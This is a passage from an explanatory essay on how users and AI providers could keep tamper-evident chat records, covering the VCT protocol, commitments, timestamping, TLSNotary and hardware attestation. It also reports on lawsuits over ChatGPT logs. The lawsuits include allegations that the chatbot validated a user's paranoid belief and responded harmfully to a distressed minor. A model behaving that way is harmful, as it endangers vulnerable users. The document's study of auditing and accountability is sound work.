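There is also evidence that repeated rewriting can damage the content of notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that keep notes on how to solve tasks. In the clearest experiment, they chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes, gave the model the correct solutions, and had it write down lessons for later use.

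When the model wrote its notes from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes. When it revised the notes after each puzzle, it solved only ten of the 19 (52.6%) by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract says that the model "fails on 54%" of the puzzles, but the main text makes clear that 54% is roughly the share it still solved.) The model had correct information throughout, so the drop must have come from how it updated its notes.

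A larger set of puzzles allowed the researchers to restrict what the model could do during an update:

| What the model may do with its notes | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but never rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original attempts and write no notes | 76.6% |

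Zhang and colleagues describe several faults in the notes. The model combined lessons from puzzles that had little in common, and it dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Ruth's note has a similar fault because it leaves out the apology.

These experiments used puzzles and other tasks with right answers, and nobody has published a comparable test of ChatGPT's notes about people. Some memory systems did better than others. When Claude Sonnet 5 managed its own notes, its performance peaked early and then declined, but it still finished above its starting level, when it had no notes. The results still give a good reason to keep the original conversations, because a person can correct a faulty note only if the evidence behind it still exists.

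### Who holds the full record in a lawsuit

In some lawsuits over deaths, the two sides disagree about a chat history that one of them stores. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him and that OpenAI has withheld the full chat logs. User settings and exports don't help much here, because the account holder is dead and someone else wants the record.

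Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit in federal court. OpenAI argued that this suit duplicated the Adams case, but on 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg allowed both to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg's ruling did not settle the complaint about the logs. A California state court has combined the Adams suit with a dozen others.

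In another case, the family had enough of the chats to quote from them. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI said the complaint quoted the logs selectively and that the excerpts needed more context. OpenAI gave the court that context under seal and said it had quoted little publicly because the material was sensitive. The company denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to blame everyone else, including Adam. A search found no later ruling on whether the family had quoted fairly.

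Both sides could be quoting the Raine logs accurately. A signature could confirm that each quoted message was genuine, but the dispute is about the surrounding messages. Only someone who has read the whole conversation can judge that dispute, and the public cannot do so while the logs are sealed.

Official investigators cannot always get conversation records easily. In February 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and the specific exchanges between the shooter and its products. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked a court to review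 the order. Part of the investigation concerns "the potential for responses to influence behaviour", which would be hard for an outsider to assess without the conversations.

### Who else may read it

Some limits on access are justified. Ruth could check her memory against a complete chat history, but a stranger could also read what she wrote there about Dana, who never agreed to have her life stored.

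In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, American courts ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The news organisations had first asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, then proposed to search them and provide only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. It said that 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to the dispute (The Decoder, *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, 2025). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the narrower proposal, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

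Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains why unrelated chats mattered to the court. OpenAI claims that its use of the articles was fair, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals. A broad sample of answers could help show whether they do. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought three measures protected them: the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties may use the material.

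These measures make it unlikely that a stranger could link a conversation to Ruth. They might not hide her from someone who knows her, since Dana could recognise the birthday story without seeing a name. The users whose chats are in the sample were not parties to the case. Deleting a chat may not have kept it out of reach, because the Times had earlier asked OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted.

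Through the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the public will be able to read some of Van Rootselaar's conversations. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI, which closed her first account in June 2025 without telling the police. She then used a second one. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that after the shooting OpenAI had shared the logs only with the Canadian police, and that the province demanded them in its suit.

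On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat material sealed. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that the company had not shown a compelling reason to override the public's general right to see court records, and that the press had already published many of the exchanges. She considered ChatGPT's responses to a user who had described herself as a minor with mental health problems a central issue in the cases, so she also refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content.

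OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation, privacy law in British Columbia and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* quotes her finding that OpenAI had "not shown the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT". She did not rule that the law can never protect a conversation with a chatbot, and another company might argue the point better.

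The judge did allow some redactions, mainly of instructions for making explosives and other weapons. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), the order gives the parties until 8 December to file versions of the complaints without the other redactions. Readers will therefore see only the parts of the conversations that the complaints quote or describe, which may be far less than a full transcript.

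A private copy at home would protect Ruth against changes by the provider, but a court could still order access to it. In the Tumbler Ridge investigation, the police sought an order for the data in the two ChatGPT accounts. CityNews' *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026) reports that they had also applied for access to journal entries and other documents on the shooter's phone, laptops and memory cards.

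## How can user and provider keep a record that neither can alter unnoticed?

Ruth and OpenAI could each dispute the other's copy of an unsigned chat. To prevent this, both would have to commit to the same text at the time of the conversation, in a way that neither could later take back.

Xing and colleagues designed Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT), published in June 2026, to keep such a record for a user's whole account. So far they have tested it only as a prototype.

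### Linking the exchanges in a conversation

The basic unit in VCT is an exchange, which consists of one message from the user and the assistant's reply. Each exchange gets a hash:

exchange hash = Hash(previous hash ‖ message ‖ reply ‖ model settings ‖ file information ‖ time)

The symbol ‖ means the program joins the pieces end to end before hashing them. The model settings include the model's name, its temperature (a number that controls how much its wording varies) and a nonce (a value meant for one use). The file information covers anything the user uploaded. The first exchange has nothing before it, so its "previous hash" is all zeros.

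Each hash is an input to the next, so the exchanges form a *hash chain*. Suppose Ruth's March conversation had three exchanges. The third hash depends on the second, which depends on the first, so the final hash, or *tail*, represents the whole conversation in order. Changing, removing or reordering exchanges gives a different tail.

The chain holds only completed exchanges, so if the server fails to return a reply, the user's message is left out too. Xing and colleagues do not discuss answers that a service shows and then withdraws, as DeepSeek did with its answer about Taiwan. If a service recorded only the final refusal, the chain would still be valid but would lack the answer the user had read.

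### One fingerprint for the whole account

A *Merkle tree* reduces many hashes to one. If an account has four conversations with hashes A, B, C and D, the program hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results together:

Merkle root = Hash(Hash(A ‖ B) ‖ Hash(C ‖ D))

If A is the hash of Ruth's March conversation, the provider can prove that the conversation belongs to the set by sending her its text, the hash B and the combined hash of C and D. Her device computes A from the text, combines it with the other two hashes and checks that the result equals the root. It does not need the other conversations. Such a proof needs at most seven hashes for 100 conversations and ten for 1,000.

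VCT uses this method twice, on top of the hash chains:

| Layer | What the program combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | Each exchange and the hash before it | Tail of the chain |
| Conversation | The tails of all versions of the conversation | Conversation root |
| Account | The roots of all conversations | Account root |

A change to any exchange therefore changes the account root.

### Signing the account root

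The provider and the user both sign the account root, the time, and a label identifying the root as an account state. The label prevents anyone from presenting the signature as agreement to something else. One pair of signatures covers everything in the account at that moment, so nobody has to sign each message separately.

When Ruth sends a message, the process works like this:

1. The server generates a reply, computes the new account root and signs it.
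2. It sends Ruth's device the reply, the new root, the signature and a Merkle proof.
3. The device checks that the update starts from the root it last stored. It then recomputes the hash of the new exchange, follows the proof up to the new root and checks the server's signature.
4. If everything matches, the device signs the new root. The server checks that signature and saves the update.

In step 3, the device uses the same neighbouring hashes to compute both the old root and the new one. Only the conversation Ruth just continued can differ between the two roots, so the provider cannot alter a March conversation unnoticed during a September update.

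Ruth's device derives her signing key from a random secret and her login password, so someone who steals only one cannot sign for her. To add another device, she uses it to scan a QR code containing the secret, then types her password on it. Changing her password would also change her signing key. Xing and colleagues' design does not cover replacing keys or recovering from theft, although a real service would need both.

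Their security argument also assumes that the device signs only after completing its checks. Providers usually write the chat apps, and a dishonest provider could release a version that signs whatever the server sends. Ruth would be safer with an app from someone else, or one whose code outsiders could inspect.

### The provider changes a March reply

Suppose the assistant replied in March, "I'm glad Dana apologised." The provider later changes the stored reply to "I'm sorry Dana never apologised." The table uses invented four-character hashes to show the effect:

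| Value | As signed | Recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| First exchange (contains the reply) | 3f9a | c071 |
| Second exchange | 81d4 | 5be2 |
| Third exchange (the tail) | e60b | 19f7 |
| Account root | 4dd2 | b85c |

If the provider changes only the reply, the second exchange still contains 3f9a as its previous hash, which no longer matches the hash of the first exchange. The provider can hide that mismatch by recomputing the later hashes, but this changes the account root to b85c. Ruth's device holds the original root, 4dd2, with both signatures. The provider can sign b85c but cannot produce Ruth's signature for it.

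If Ruth kept the original conversation, its Merkle proof and the signed root, she can show anyone that the provider committed to "I'm glad Dana apologised." She does not need the provider's cooperation to do this.

If Ruth has only the signed root, she can ask the provider for a March conversation that leads to 4dd2, which the altered version will not do. An auditor or a court should receive the text directly from the provider, because otherwise the provider could claim that Ruth had invented the altered version. If the provider sends the altered version, the auditor will know that the provider failed to produce the text it signed, but not what that text was.

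Ruth might also read the altered reply without any warning. Her device checks new exchanges as they arrive, but it can check an old one only if the app requests a proof along with the text. An app built to protect her would request the proof whenever she scrolled back.

### What the user has to keep

VCT leaves the full conversations on the server, so a device needs to keep only the latest signed account root, some synchronisation times and its key material. This saves space, but Ruth cannot recover the original reply from a root because a hash does not contain the text. If she knew all the other fields, she could test a guess at the reply, but the test would fail if even one comma were wrong.

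A copy of the text may not be enough either. Ruth also needs the Merkle proof and the matching signed root. Her device replaces its stored root after every update, while the provider keeps the older ones. An export would also have to preserve the exact times, model settings and file information, because the hash includes them all.

VCT's sharing feature can avoid this problem. The user selects some exchanges, the server arranges them in a new hash chain, and both parties sign the chain's tail. Anyone can check the resulting package without contacting the server, even after the user deletes the original conversation. Xing and colleagues intended the feature for showing conversations to other people, but Ruth could make a package of the March conversation and keep it for herself.

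These packages do not prevent selective quotation, which OpenAI alleged in the Raine case. The new chain has no links to exchanges the user left out, so a reader can detect whether exchanges were removed after signing but not whether they were omitted before it. To rule out omissions, the reader would have to check the complete conversation against its conversation root.

### Regenerated replies and deleted conversations

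When a user asks for another answer or edits an earlier message, VCT starts a new branch from that point and keeps the old one. Suppose the assistant told Ruth that Dana "should have known better" and Ruth asked it to try again. The record would hold both replies, and the provider could not drop the rejected one without changing the conversation root.

VCT also uses branches when someone continues the same conversation on two devices at once. Merging the accounts preserves both continuations.

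A user can delete a whole conversation, but VCT has no operation for deleting a single exchange. When Ruth deletes the March conversation, the server replaces its root in the account tree with a new value:

deleted root = Hash("DEL_SESSION" ‖ old conversation root ‖ time of deletion)

Both parties sign the new account root, and the server removes or hides the text. Ruth's other devices must register the deletion before they can add anything to the account. This prevents her laptop from continuing a conversation she has just deleted on her phone.

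If Ruth looked for the March conversation in September, having forgotten that she deleted it, the deletion marker and her signature would show when her key had approved the removal. A provider that dropped old messages on its own, as CHAI did, could not produce that signature. However, the signature cannot stop a provider from deleting messages or refusing to show them.

### When two devices show different histories

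A *split view* occurs when a server shows different devices incompatible versions of the same history. Under VCT, the server would struggle to plant a fake exchange on Ruth's laptop, because the laptop accepts exchanges from her phone only if her key has already signed them. It could more easily withhold a real one. For example, Ruth might describe Dana's apology in a conversation on her phone, then look for that conversation on her laptop in September and not find it because the server never passed it on.

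Her devices can detect this by comparing their signed account roots over an encrypted connection, which Xing and colleagues call *gossip*. Each device first requests the latest updates from the server, and Ruth stops chatting until the comparison is over. The devices then exchange their roots and check the signatures. If the roots match, both devices have the same history; otherwise, the server has given them different ones.

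A server might deliver the missing conversation late to avoid detection. Suppose the laptop confirmed an account state on 10 March and requested updates on 1 April, but a conversation from 20 March first arrived in May. The laptop would reject it, because the server should have sent it on 1 April. This rule depends on accurate timestamps, so a wrong clock could cause a false alarm.

The evidence for a split view is weaker than Xing and colleagues suggest. Their procedure for outside checkers accepts any two different account roots with valid signatures. But an honest account gets a new root after every exchange, so Ruth's roots from March and April would also pass. The comparison is meaningful only if both devices updated first, and a checker can't tell this from the roots alone. A dishonest user could therefore accuse an honest provider by presenting two old roots. The server already stores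 the signed updates that connect such roots, so a fairer procedure would let the provider respond by showing them.

A user with only one device has no other device to compare it with. A replacement phone is also vulnerable, because it receives its secret from the old phone but its account root from the server, which could supply an outdated one. Copying the latest signed root from the old phone along with the secret would let the new phone check the server's root against it.

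### Speed and storage

Xing and colleagues wrote their prototype in Python and ran it on one computer with a recent Intel laptop processor. They repeated each measurement 50 times. Here are the average times:

| Operation | Conversations in the account | Text per exchange | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, branch, delete or merge | None or one | Very short | About 0.3 ms |
| Add, branch or delete | 100 | Very short | 6.8–7.4 ms |
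| Merge updates from several devices | 100 | Very short | About 18.5 ms |
| Add, branch or delete | 20 | About 21 KB | 8.5–9.1 ms |
| Merge updates from several devices | 20 | About 21 KB | About 58 ms |

Someone waiting for a chatbot's reply would hardly notice any of these delays. However, the measurements leave out the network, permanent storage and the generation of the reply. Nobody has tested VCT under the load of a real service, but the prototype's server recomputed more hashes than necessary, so a better implementation could be faster.

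In the test with 20 conversations and about 21 KB per exchange, hashes, signatures and related data added about 21 KB to 2.30 MB of conversation text, or 0.9%. This percentage was low because the exchanges were long. With placeholder exchanges of about 41 bytes, the security data took up roughly three times as much space as the text.

Ruth's chats would probably fall in between. That account had about 100 exchanges, with roughly 200 bytes of security data for each. If her exchanges averaged 1,000 bytes, the overhead would be about 20%, but even 10,000 exchanges would add only about 2 MB. Xing and colleagues did not test years of use, during which signatures and deletion markers would accumulate.

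The prototype also detected every alteration and invalid signature in its designers' security tests. Because the designers chose the tests, the results show that the program behaves as intended but are weaker evidence of how it would handle attacks they did not think of.

### How dishonest can the parties be?

The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its threat model allows both the user and the server to break the rules, but according to its limitations section, the security analysis assumes "honest-but-curious participants". In cryptography, these are parties who follow the protocol while trying to learn more than they should, so the term excludes a provider that rewrites a March reply.

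The basic argument that tampering can be detected does not seem to need an honest server. It assumes only that nobody can find two texts with the same hash or forge a signature. The statement in the limitations section may therefore be a drafting error, but Xing and colleagues should clarify it before anyone relies on their proofs. Detecting split views also requires the user's devices to behave honestly and eventually compare their roots.

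VCT does not protect outsiders if the user and the provider collude. Together they hold both keys, so they could sign a conversation that never took place or give it a false date. This hardly matters when Ruth is checking her own memory, but it would matter to Dana if Ruth used the record against her.

### Adding the hidden inputs

VCT does not sign operator instructions or saved memories. Suppose the assistant denied Dana's apology in September because it had received the note "Friend Dana forgot user's birthday." The signed exchange would contain Ruth's question and the false answer, but not the note. If Ruth asked what had caused the mistake, the provider could show her a different note or none at all.

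An extension of VCT could close this gap by adding two values to each exchange. Xing and colleagues do not propose it, but the new formula might look like this:

exchange hash = Hash(previous hash ‖ message ‖ reply ‖ model settings ‖ file information ‖ instructions commitment ‖ memory commitment ‖ time)

A *commitment* fixes a text without revealing it. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing language-model services, gives a common formula for one, Hash(m ‖ r), where m is the text and r is a random value. If the hash did not include r, someone could discover the text by hashing likely candidates until one matched. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties a commitment needs: *hiding*, meaning that it reveals nothing about the text, and *binding*, meaning that nobody can later pass off a different text as the original.

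The provider could give Ruth the inserted memories and their random value with each reply, because the memories are about her. It could reveal the operator instructions only to an auditor or a court. In either case, the recipient could check that the text was the one the provider had committed to in September.

Researchers have proposed similar commitments for the interfaces that software companies use to send requests to models. *AEX* (2026) includes separate hashes for the customer's request and the model's output. An optional hash covers the request that the service ran after rewriting it, and inserting a saved memory would count as rewriting. But that hash covers only a "publicly explainable" request, which might exclude confidential instructions. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for verifying what a model provider computes, commits to the provider's hidden prompt. When the prompt changes,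 the provider makes a new commitment with a fresh random value.

If the provider used a different random value for each user's commitment, Ruth could not tell whether her assistant had the same instructions as everyone else's. The provider could instead publish one commitment for each version of its instructions. Ruth could then check whether hers matched the public one without reading the instructions.

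A commitment does not prove that the model received the committed text, because the provider could commit to a harmless note and give the model a different one. *IMMACULATE* describes two ways to verify the computation itself. Trusted hardware runs at nearly normal speed but requires trust in the hardware, while cryptographic proofs offer stronger guarantees but require much more computation. Even without either, a commitment would make lying harder, because the provider would have to choose its false note in September, before it knew which replies anyone would question.

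The account tree could also include every version of each saved memory, so Ruth could check whether the note about the birthday had ever mentioned the apology.

### Deletion leaves a permanent trace

Some users will object that a deleted conversation should disappear completely. VCT keeps the old conversation root and the time of deletion, so someone with access to these records could learn that Ruth deleted a conversation the day after an argument with Dana. That might be revealing even without the text.

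Someone might also use the root to confirm a suspicion about the text. They would need the exact wording of every exchange, along with the times and settings, so this would be difficult for a long conversation. It would be easier for a single short exchange if they already knew most of the details.

Adding a random value to each exchange, and deleting that value along with the text, would make such guessing impractical, for the same reason that a random value protects a commitment. VCT's nonce could do this if it were random and secret. But Xing and colleagues include it among the settings for reproducing a model's output, and the settings in their prototype's tests contained only a model name and a temperature, with no nonce.

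The time of deletion would remain. Removing it would weaken the protection against the provider, who could then erase the March conversation and claim that it had never existed. As a compromise, users could be allowed to close an old account tree and start a new one, accepting that they could no longer prove anything about the conversations in the old tree. Xing and colleagues suggest pruning old data in future versions, but they want old states to remain verifiable. That makes sense for the investigators and auditors they have in mind, but an ordinary user might prefer to be able to discard old records.

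A signed deletion also does not prove the text is gone. VCT lets the server hide the text instead of removing it, depending on what the law requires, and an outsider cannot see whether backups still exist. Xing and colleagues do not work out how a permanent hash would fit with a legal right to erasure.

### Signatures remove deniability

Another objection is that a signed record could do more harm if it leaked. If someone stole an unsigned copy of Ruth's chats, she could say that the thief had made it up, but she could not plausibly say this about a copy with a valid proof and her signature. If she had written something cruel about Dana in a bad moment, Dana could be certain that Ruth wrote it. Some secure messaging systems are designed to allow this kind of denial, but Xing and colleagues reject deniability because they want records to hold up in disputes.

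Ruth might lose less in court than this suggests, because judges and investigators already use chat histories without such signatures. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, for example, an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of his intent. But this does not help someone whose former friend has a stolen copy and no access to the provider's logs.

If only the provider signed, its signature would still be strong evidence of what Ruth had typed, and she would lose her protection against messages the provider invented in her name.

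*Message franking* is a partial solution. Facebook introduced it in 2016 for encrypted conversations in Messenger, so that users could report abusive messages that the company could not read. The sender's app uses a random value to make a commitment to each message, and Facebook tags the commitment using its own secret key. To report a message, the recipient reveals its text and the random value, and Facebook uses its key to check that the tag is genuine.

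Only Facebook can check the tag, because checking it requires the secret key. Facebook could also have created a valid tag for any message. A stranger who finds the message and its tag therefore has no mathematical proof that the sender wrote it.

An AI assistant's provider should not hold the key, because it is the party Ruth wants to check. An independent auditor could hold it instead. Ruth's device and the provider would each send the auditor a commitment to the same exchange. If the two matched, the auditor would return a dated tag without seeing the text. In September, Ruth could show the auditor her copy of the March conversation and learn whether it was genuine. Someone who stole her copy could not check it without the auditor's help.

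The user would have to trust the auditor to protect the key and answer honestly. A court could order the auditor to confirm a message, but if the auditor closed down and destroyed the key, nobody could check her records. She would also be unable to prove to the public what the provider had written. That may be a reasonable trade-off if she mainly wants to check her own memory, but a signature would serve her better in a lawsuit against the provider.

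### A possible common format

If every provider used its own format, Ruth would need different software to check each one's records. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The format is designed mainly to let auditors examine what AI agents did while carrying out tasks for organisations.

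A record in this format can contain messages, the agent's use of software tools, its written reasoning and system events, including changes to its instructions. It can therefore include some of the hidden inputs that VCT leaves out, although a company could still omit them. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent's visible reasoning may differ from the process that produced its actions, so signing that reasoning would not make it accurate.

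The format protects each record with a hash and a signature. Its standard envelope carries only one signature, so Ruth and the provider would need an additional mechanism to both sign a record. The draft recommends keeping records for at least 12 months, which would cover the six months between Ruth's two conversations. It bases this recommendation on audit and compliance rules and does not mention people who want to check their memories.

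The proposal is still at an early stage. Slides for the March 2026 IETF meeting presented it as a way to address the IETF's lack of a standard for such records. IETF slides from July described a plan to place the records inside vCon, an existing format for storing conversations, where a company could remove a sensitive piece of reasoning and keep the rest. A separate IETF draft gives the technical details.

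Birkholz and colleagues published a revision of their draft on 31 August 2026. It is still an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. A search found no sign that an IETF working group had adopted it.

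## Can a user make a credible record without the provider's help?

VCT works only if the provider signs. Ruth can still keep a record without the provider's cooperation, but how much effort she should put in depends on who has to believe it. A file that convinces her may not convince Dana or a judge, and even a file that everyone accepts as genuine could leave out an awkward conversation. The methods below differ in whether the record convinces Ruth, whether it convinces a stranger, and whether it shows that nothing is missing.

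### A saved copy

In March, Ruth could paste the conversation into a document or request an official export, then leave the file alone. When the assistant claims in September that Dana never apologised, Ruth can open the file and read her own message. That may be enough for a private question like this, but she has to trust her computer and remember correctly that she never edited the file, even though her memory is what she wants to check.

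Like an unsigned export, the file proves nothing to a stranger, and it contains only what she chose to save. The birthday conversation probably seemed too trivial to keep in March, so she would do better to save everything once a month than to save only what feels important.

### Hash chains and timestamps

Ruth could link her saved conversations in a hash chain, as VCT does with exchanges. But anyone who can edit the files on her laptop, including Ruth, could also rebuild the chain, so she needs to store its latest hash where none of these people can change it.

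A timestamping service provides such a place. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a method that keeps the document private, because the service needs only its hash. The service links the hashes into one chain, which fixes their order. Ruth's entry depends on what other customers submitted before her, and later entries depend on hers. To backdate a document, someone would have to rebuild a chain whose pieces other people already hold. Haber and Stornetta designed the method to make it impractical for a user to backdate or forward-date a document, even with the service's help.

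The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows one of Surety's hashes printed in the New York Times. Anyone who wanted to rewrite the chain up to that point would also have to change the printed newspapers.

Haber and Stornetta write in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that a timestamp certificate shows that a document "existed in exactly its current form" at the stated time. A certificate from March lets Ruth check whether anyone has edited her file since. It also shows a stranger that she did not make up the conversation in September after falling out with Dana. It does not show that the assistant wrote any of the text, because she could have invented the whole exchange in March.

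It also does not show that the record is complete. Ruth could leave a conversation out before she requests the timestamp. She could even keep two chains, one with the apology and one without, timestamp both, and later show whichever suits her. Regular timestamps limit her only in that she cannot remove an entry unnoticed from a chain she has already timestamped.

### A witness in the web session

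To show that the text came from the provider, Ruth needs evidence from the provider's server. Her browser uses TLS, the protocol behind "https", to check that each reply is authentic, but she can't prove the result to anyone else. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the browser and the server share the same secret key, so a user can alter a reply and compute a matching checksum. A TLS transcript that Ruth recorded alone is therefore no better evidence than a screenshot.

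TLSNotary, an open-source project from a research lab at the Ethereum Foundation, solves this by adding a witness. Someone who wants to check the session can be the witness, or a *notary* can do it for them. In the project's default mode, the process works like this:

1. Ruth's software and the notary set up the TLS connection together. Each holds only part of the session key, so Ruth cannot forge a reply by herself.
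2. Her device sends the request to the provider's server, which sees an ordinary connection. She can read the reply, but the notary cannot.
3. The notary signs commitments to the exchanged data and to the server's identity. This signed statement is an *attestation*.
4. Later, Ruth reveals as much of the text as she likes. The reader checks it against the commitments, the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

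The notary learns when the session took place, how long the requests and responses were, how many round trips they took and which encryption method the connection used. It does not learn the text or which server Ruth contacted.

*DECO* (2019), which describes a related protocol, states the guarantee formally. If a verifier accepts a result b about a server S, then the user must have sent a query Q to S in a TLS session and received the response R = S(Q), with b = Stmt(R), where Stmt is the statement to check. In Ruth's case, Q could be a request to open the March conversation, R the text the server returned, and Stmt the question of whether R contains "I'm glad Dana apologised."

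So the proof shows only what the server sent in that session. If the provider had already changed the March reply, the notary would attest to the altered version. Ruth would do better to notarise the conversation in April and again in September. If the two attested texts differed, a stranger could see that the history had changed. But if the service lets users edit messages, Ruth might have made the change herself.

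She could also mislead people with a genuine reply by typing "Write the sentence 'Dana never apologised'", then revealing the answer and hiding the request. A careful reader would ask to see the whole exchange.

#### Who has to trust the witness?

TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) describes two limits of the method. The witness must be present during the session and cannot be added afterwards. The proof also fully convinces only the witness, because an outsider cannot rule out that the witness and the user invented the session together.

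If Dana were the person Ruth needed to convince, Dana could act as the witness while Ruth opened the March conversation. Dana would then not have to trust a notary, though a judge who saw the attestation a year later would. Ruth could ask several independent notaries for attestations so that a cheat would have to corrupt more than one, but asking several would take more work.

The project's FAQ says that the protocol "does not have trust assumptions". This is true only for the two participants, and even they rely on the certificate system that identifies the server.

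#### How long it takes

TLSNotary also has a faster *proxy mode*, in which the witness passes the encrypted traffic between Ruth and the server. Afterwards, her software proves that the text she reveals matches that traffic. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) warns that an attacker who controls the network between the witness and the server could substitute a fake server. The witness also learns which site Ruth is using, and the site may block the connection if it comes from a data centre.

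TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives average times for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response on simulated networks:

| Connection | Default mode, in a browser | Proxy mode, in a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 15.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Mobile 5G | 11.4 s | 1.9 s |
| Fibre | 4.8 s | 1.4 s |

The default mode is slow mostly because Ruth's device has to upload about 30 MB before the connection begins. At 5 Mbps, the upload alone takes about 52 seconds.

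Long responses add little time. In the project's tests outside a browser, a 50 KB response, or roughly 8,000 words, added about 1.2 seconds in the default mode. Sending text requires far more extra upload than receiving it. The FAQ estimates about 10 MB for every 1 KB sent and 40 KB for every 1 KB received, though these figures predate an upgrade planned for 2025 and may have changed. Ruth would still probably save time by notarising one visit to her chat history instead of every message as she writes it.

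#### Tests with chatbots

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (*VET Your Agent*, 2025) notarised conversations with commercial language models as a way to check AI agents whose operators might tamper with the output. A user could apply the same method to a chat. Each new message was about 500 bytes long and each reply about 1 KB.

| Model | Without a notary | First notarised message | 32nd notarised message |
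|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |

The delay grew because the software resent the whole conversation with each message. Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically less than threefold, but by the 32nd message it was more than threefold for four of the five models they tested. They also used cloud computers with far faster connections than most people have at home.

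Grigor and colleagues tested their method through the interfaces that companies sell to software developers, so their results don't show that it works with the ChatGPT app. The GPT-4o requests went through another company, RedPill, and a proof from those sessions would identify RedPill's server, not OpenAI's. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still present old proofs as new or show only the convenient ones.

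For consumer accounts, Reclaim Protocol lists a ready-made tool for proving a ChatGPT user's email address and saved memories. A dated proof of the note about Dana's birthday would help Ruth. But the vendor's listing includes no test results and still gives ChatGPT's former web address.

Most people would struggle to use TLSNotary today. According to TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)*, the project has shut down its public notary, so Ruth would have to find an independent person willing to run one. The software supports TLS 1.2 but not the newer TLS 1.3, and PSE, the lab behind it, listed work on TLS 1.3 as paused in its roadmap. TLSNotary announced its first beta release in November 2026 and was still working towards general availability.

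### Hardware that identifies the software

A notarised session shows which server sent a reply, but not which program or model produced it. *Hardware attestation* can help identify them. Some processors have a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area that shields the programs inside it from the machine's operator. The chip hashes the program it loads and signs that hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Ruth's device can compare the hash with that of the published software.

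This check identifies the program running at the time but leaves no record of the conversation. To create one, the program would have to sign each exchange with a key tied to the attestation, and Ruth would have to keep the signatures. As with VCT, the signatures would cover the note about Dana's birthday only if they also covered hidden inputs.

The provider has to build its service this way, so Ruth cannot arrange it by herself. She could instead send her messages through a *TEE proxy*, a program in protected hardware that forwards them to an ordinary provider and attests to what came back. In tests by Grigor and colleagues, the proxy increased the time for a GPT-4o reply only from 2.18 to 2.29 seconds. But unlike a TLSNotary witness, the proxy handles the unencrypted text, so Ruth's privacy depends on the hardware.

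Running a service in a trusted execution environment (TEE) does not ensure that users' text stays inside it, as Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. Their system checks that the server's temporary key for the connection was created inside the TEE, and it holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds.

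Physical access is a harder problem. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, estimates that an attack called TEE.fail costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes once someone can reach the machine. An attacker who extracts the chip's attestation key can sign false reports. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to prove that a machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation able to keep attackers away from it. That helps against outsiders, but Ruth wants to check the provider, which controls who can touch the machine if it runs its own data centre.

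Cryptographers can also prove, without special hardware, that a model produced a given output, but Grigor and colleagues found that this took about 15 seconds per output for a network with 61,000 parameters, whereas modern language models have billions.

### Assistants whose provider cannot read the history

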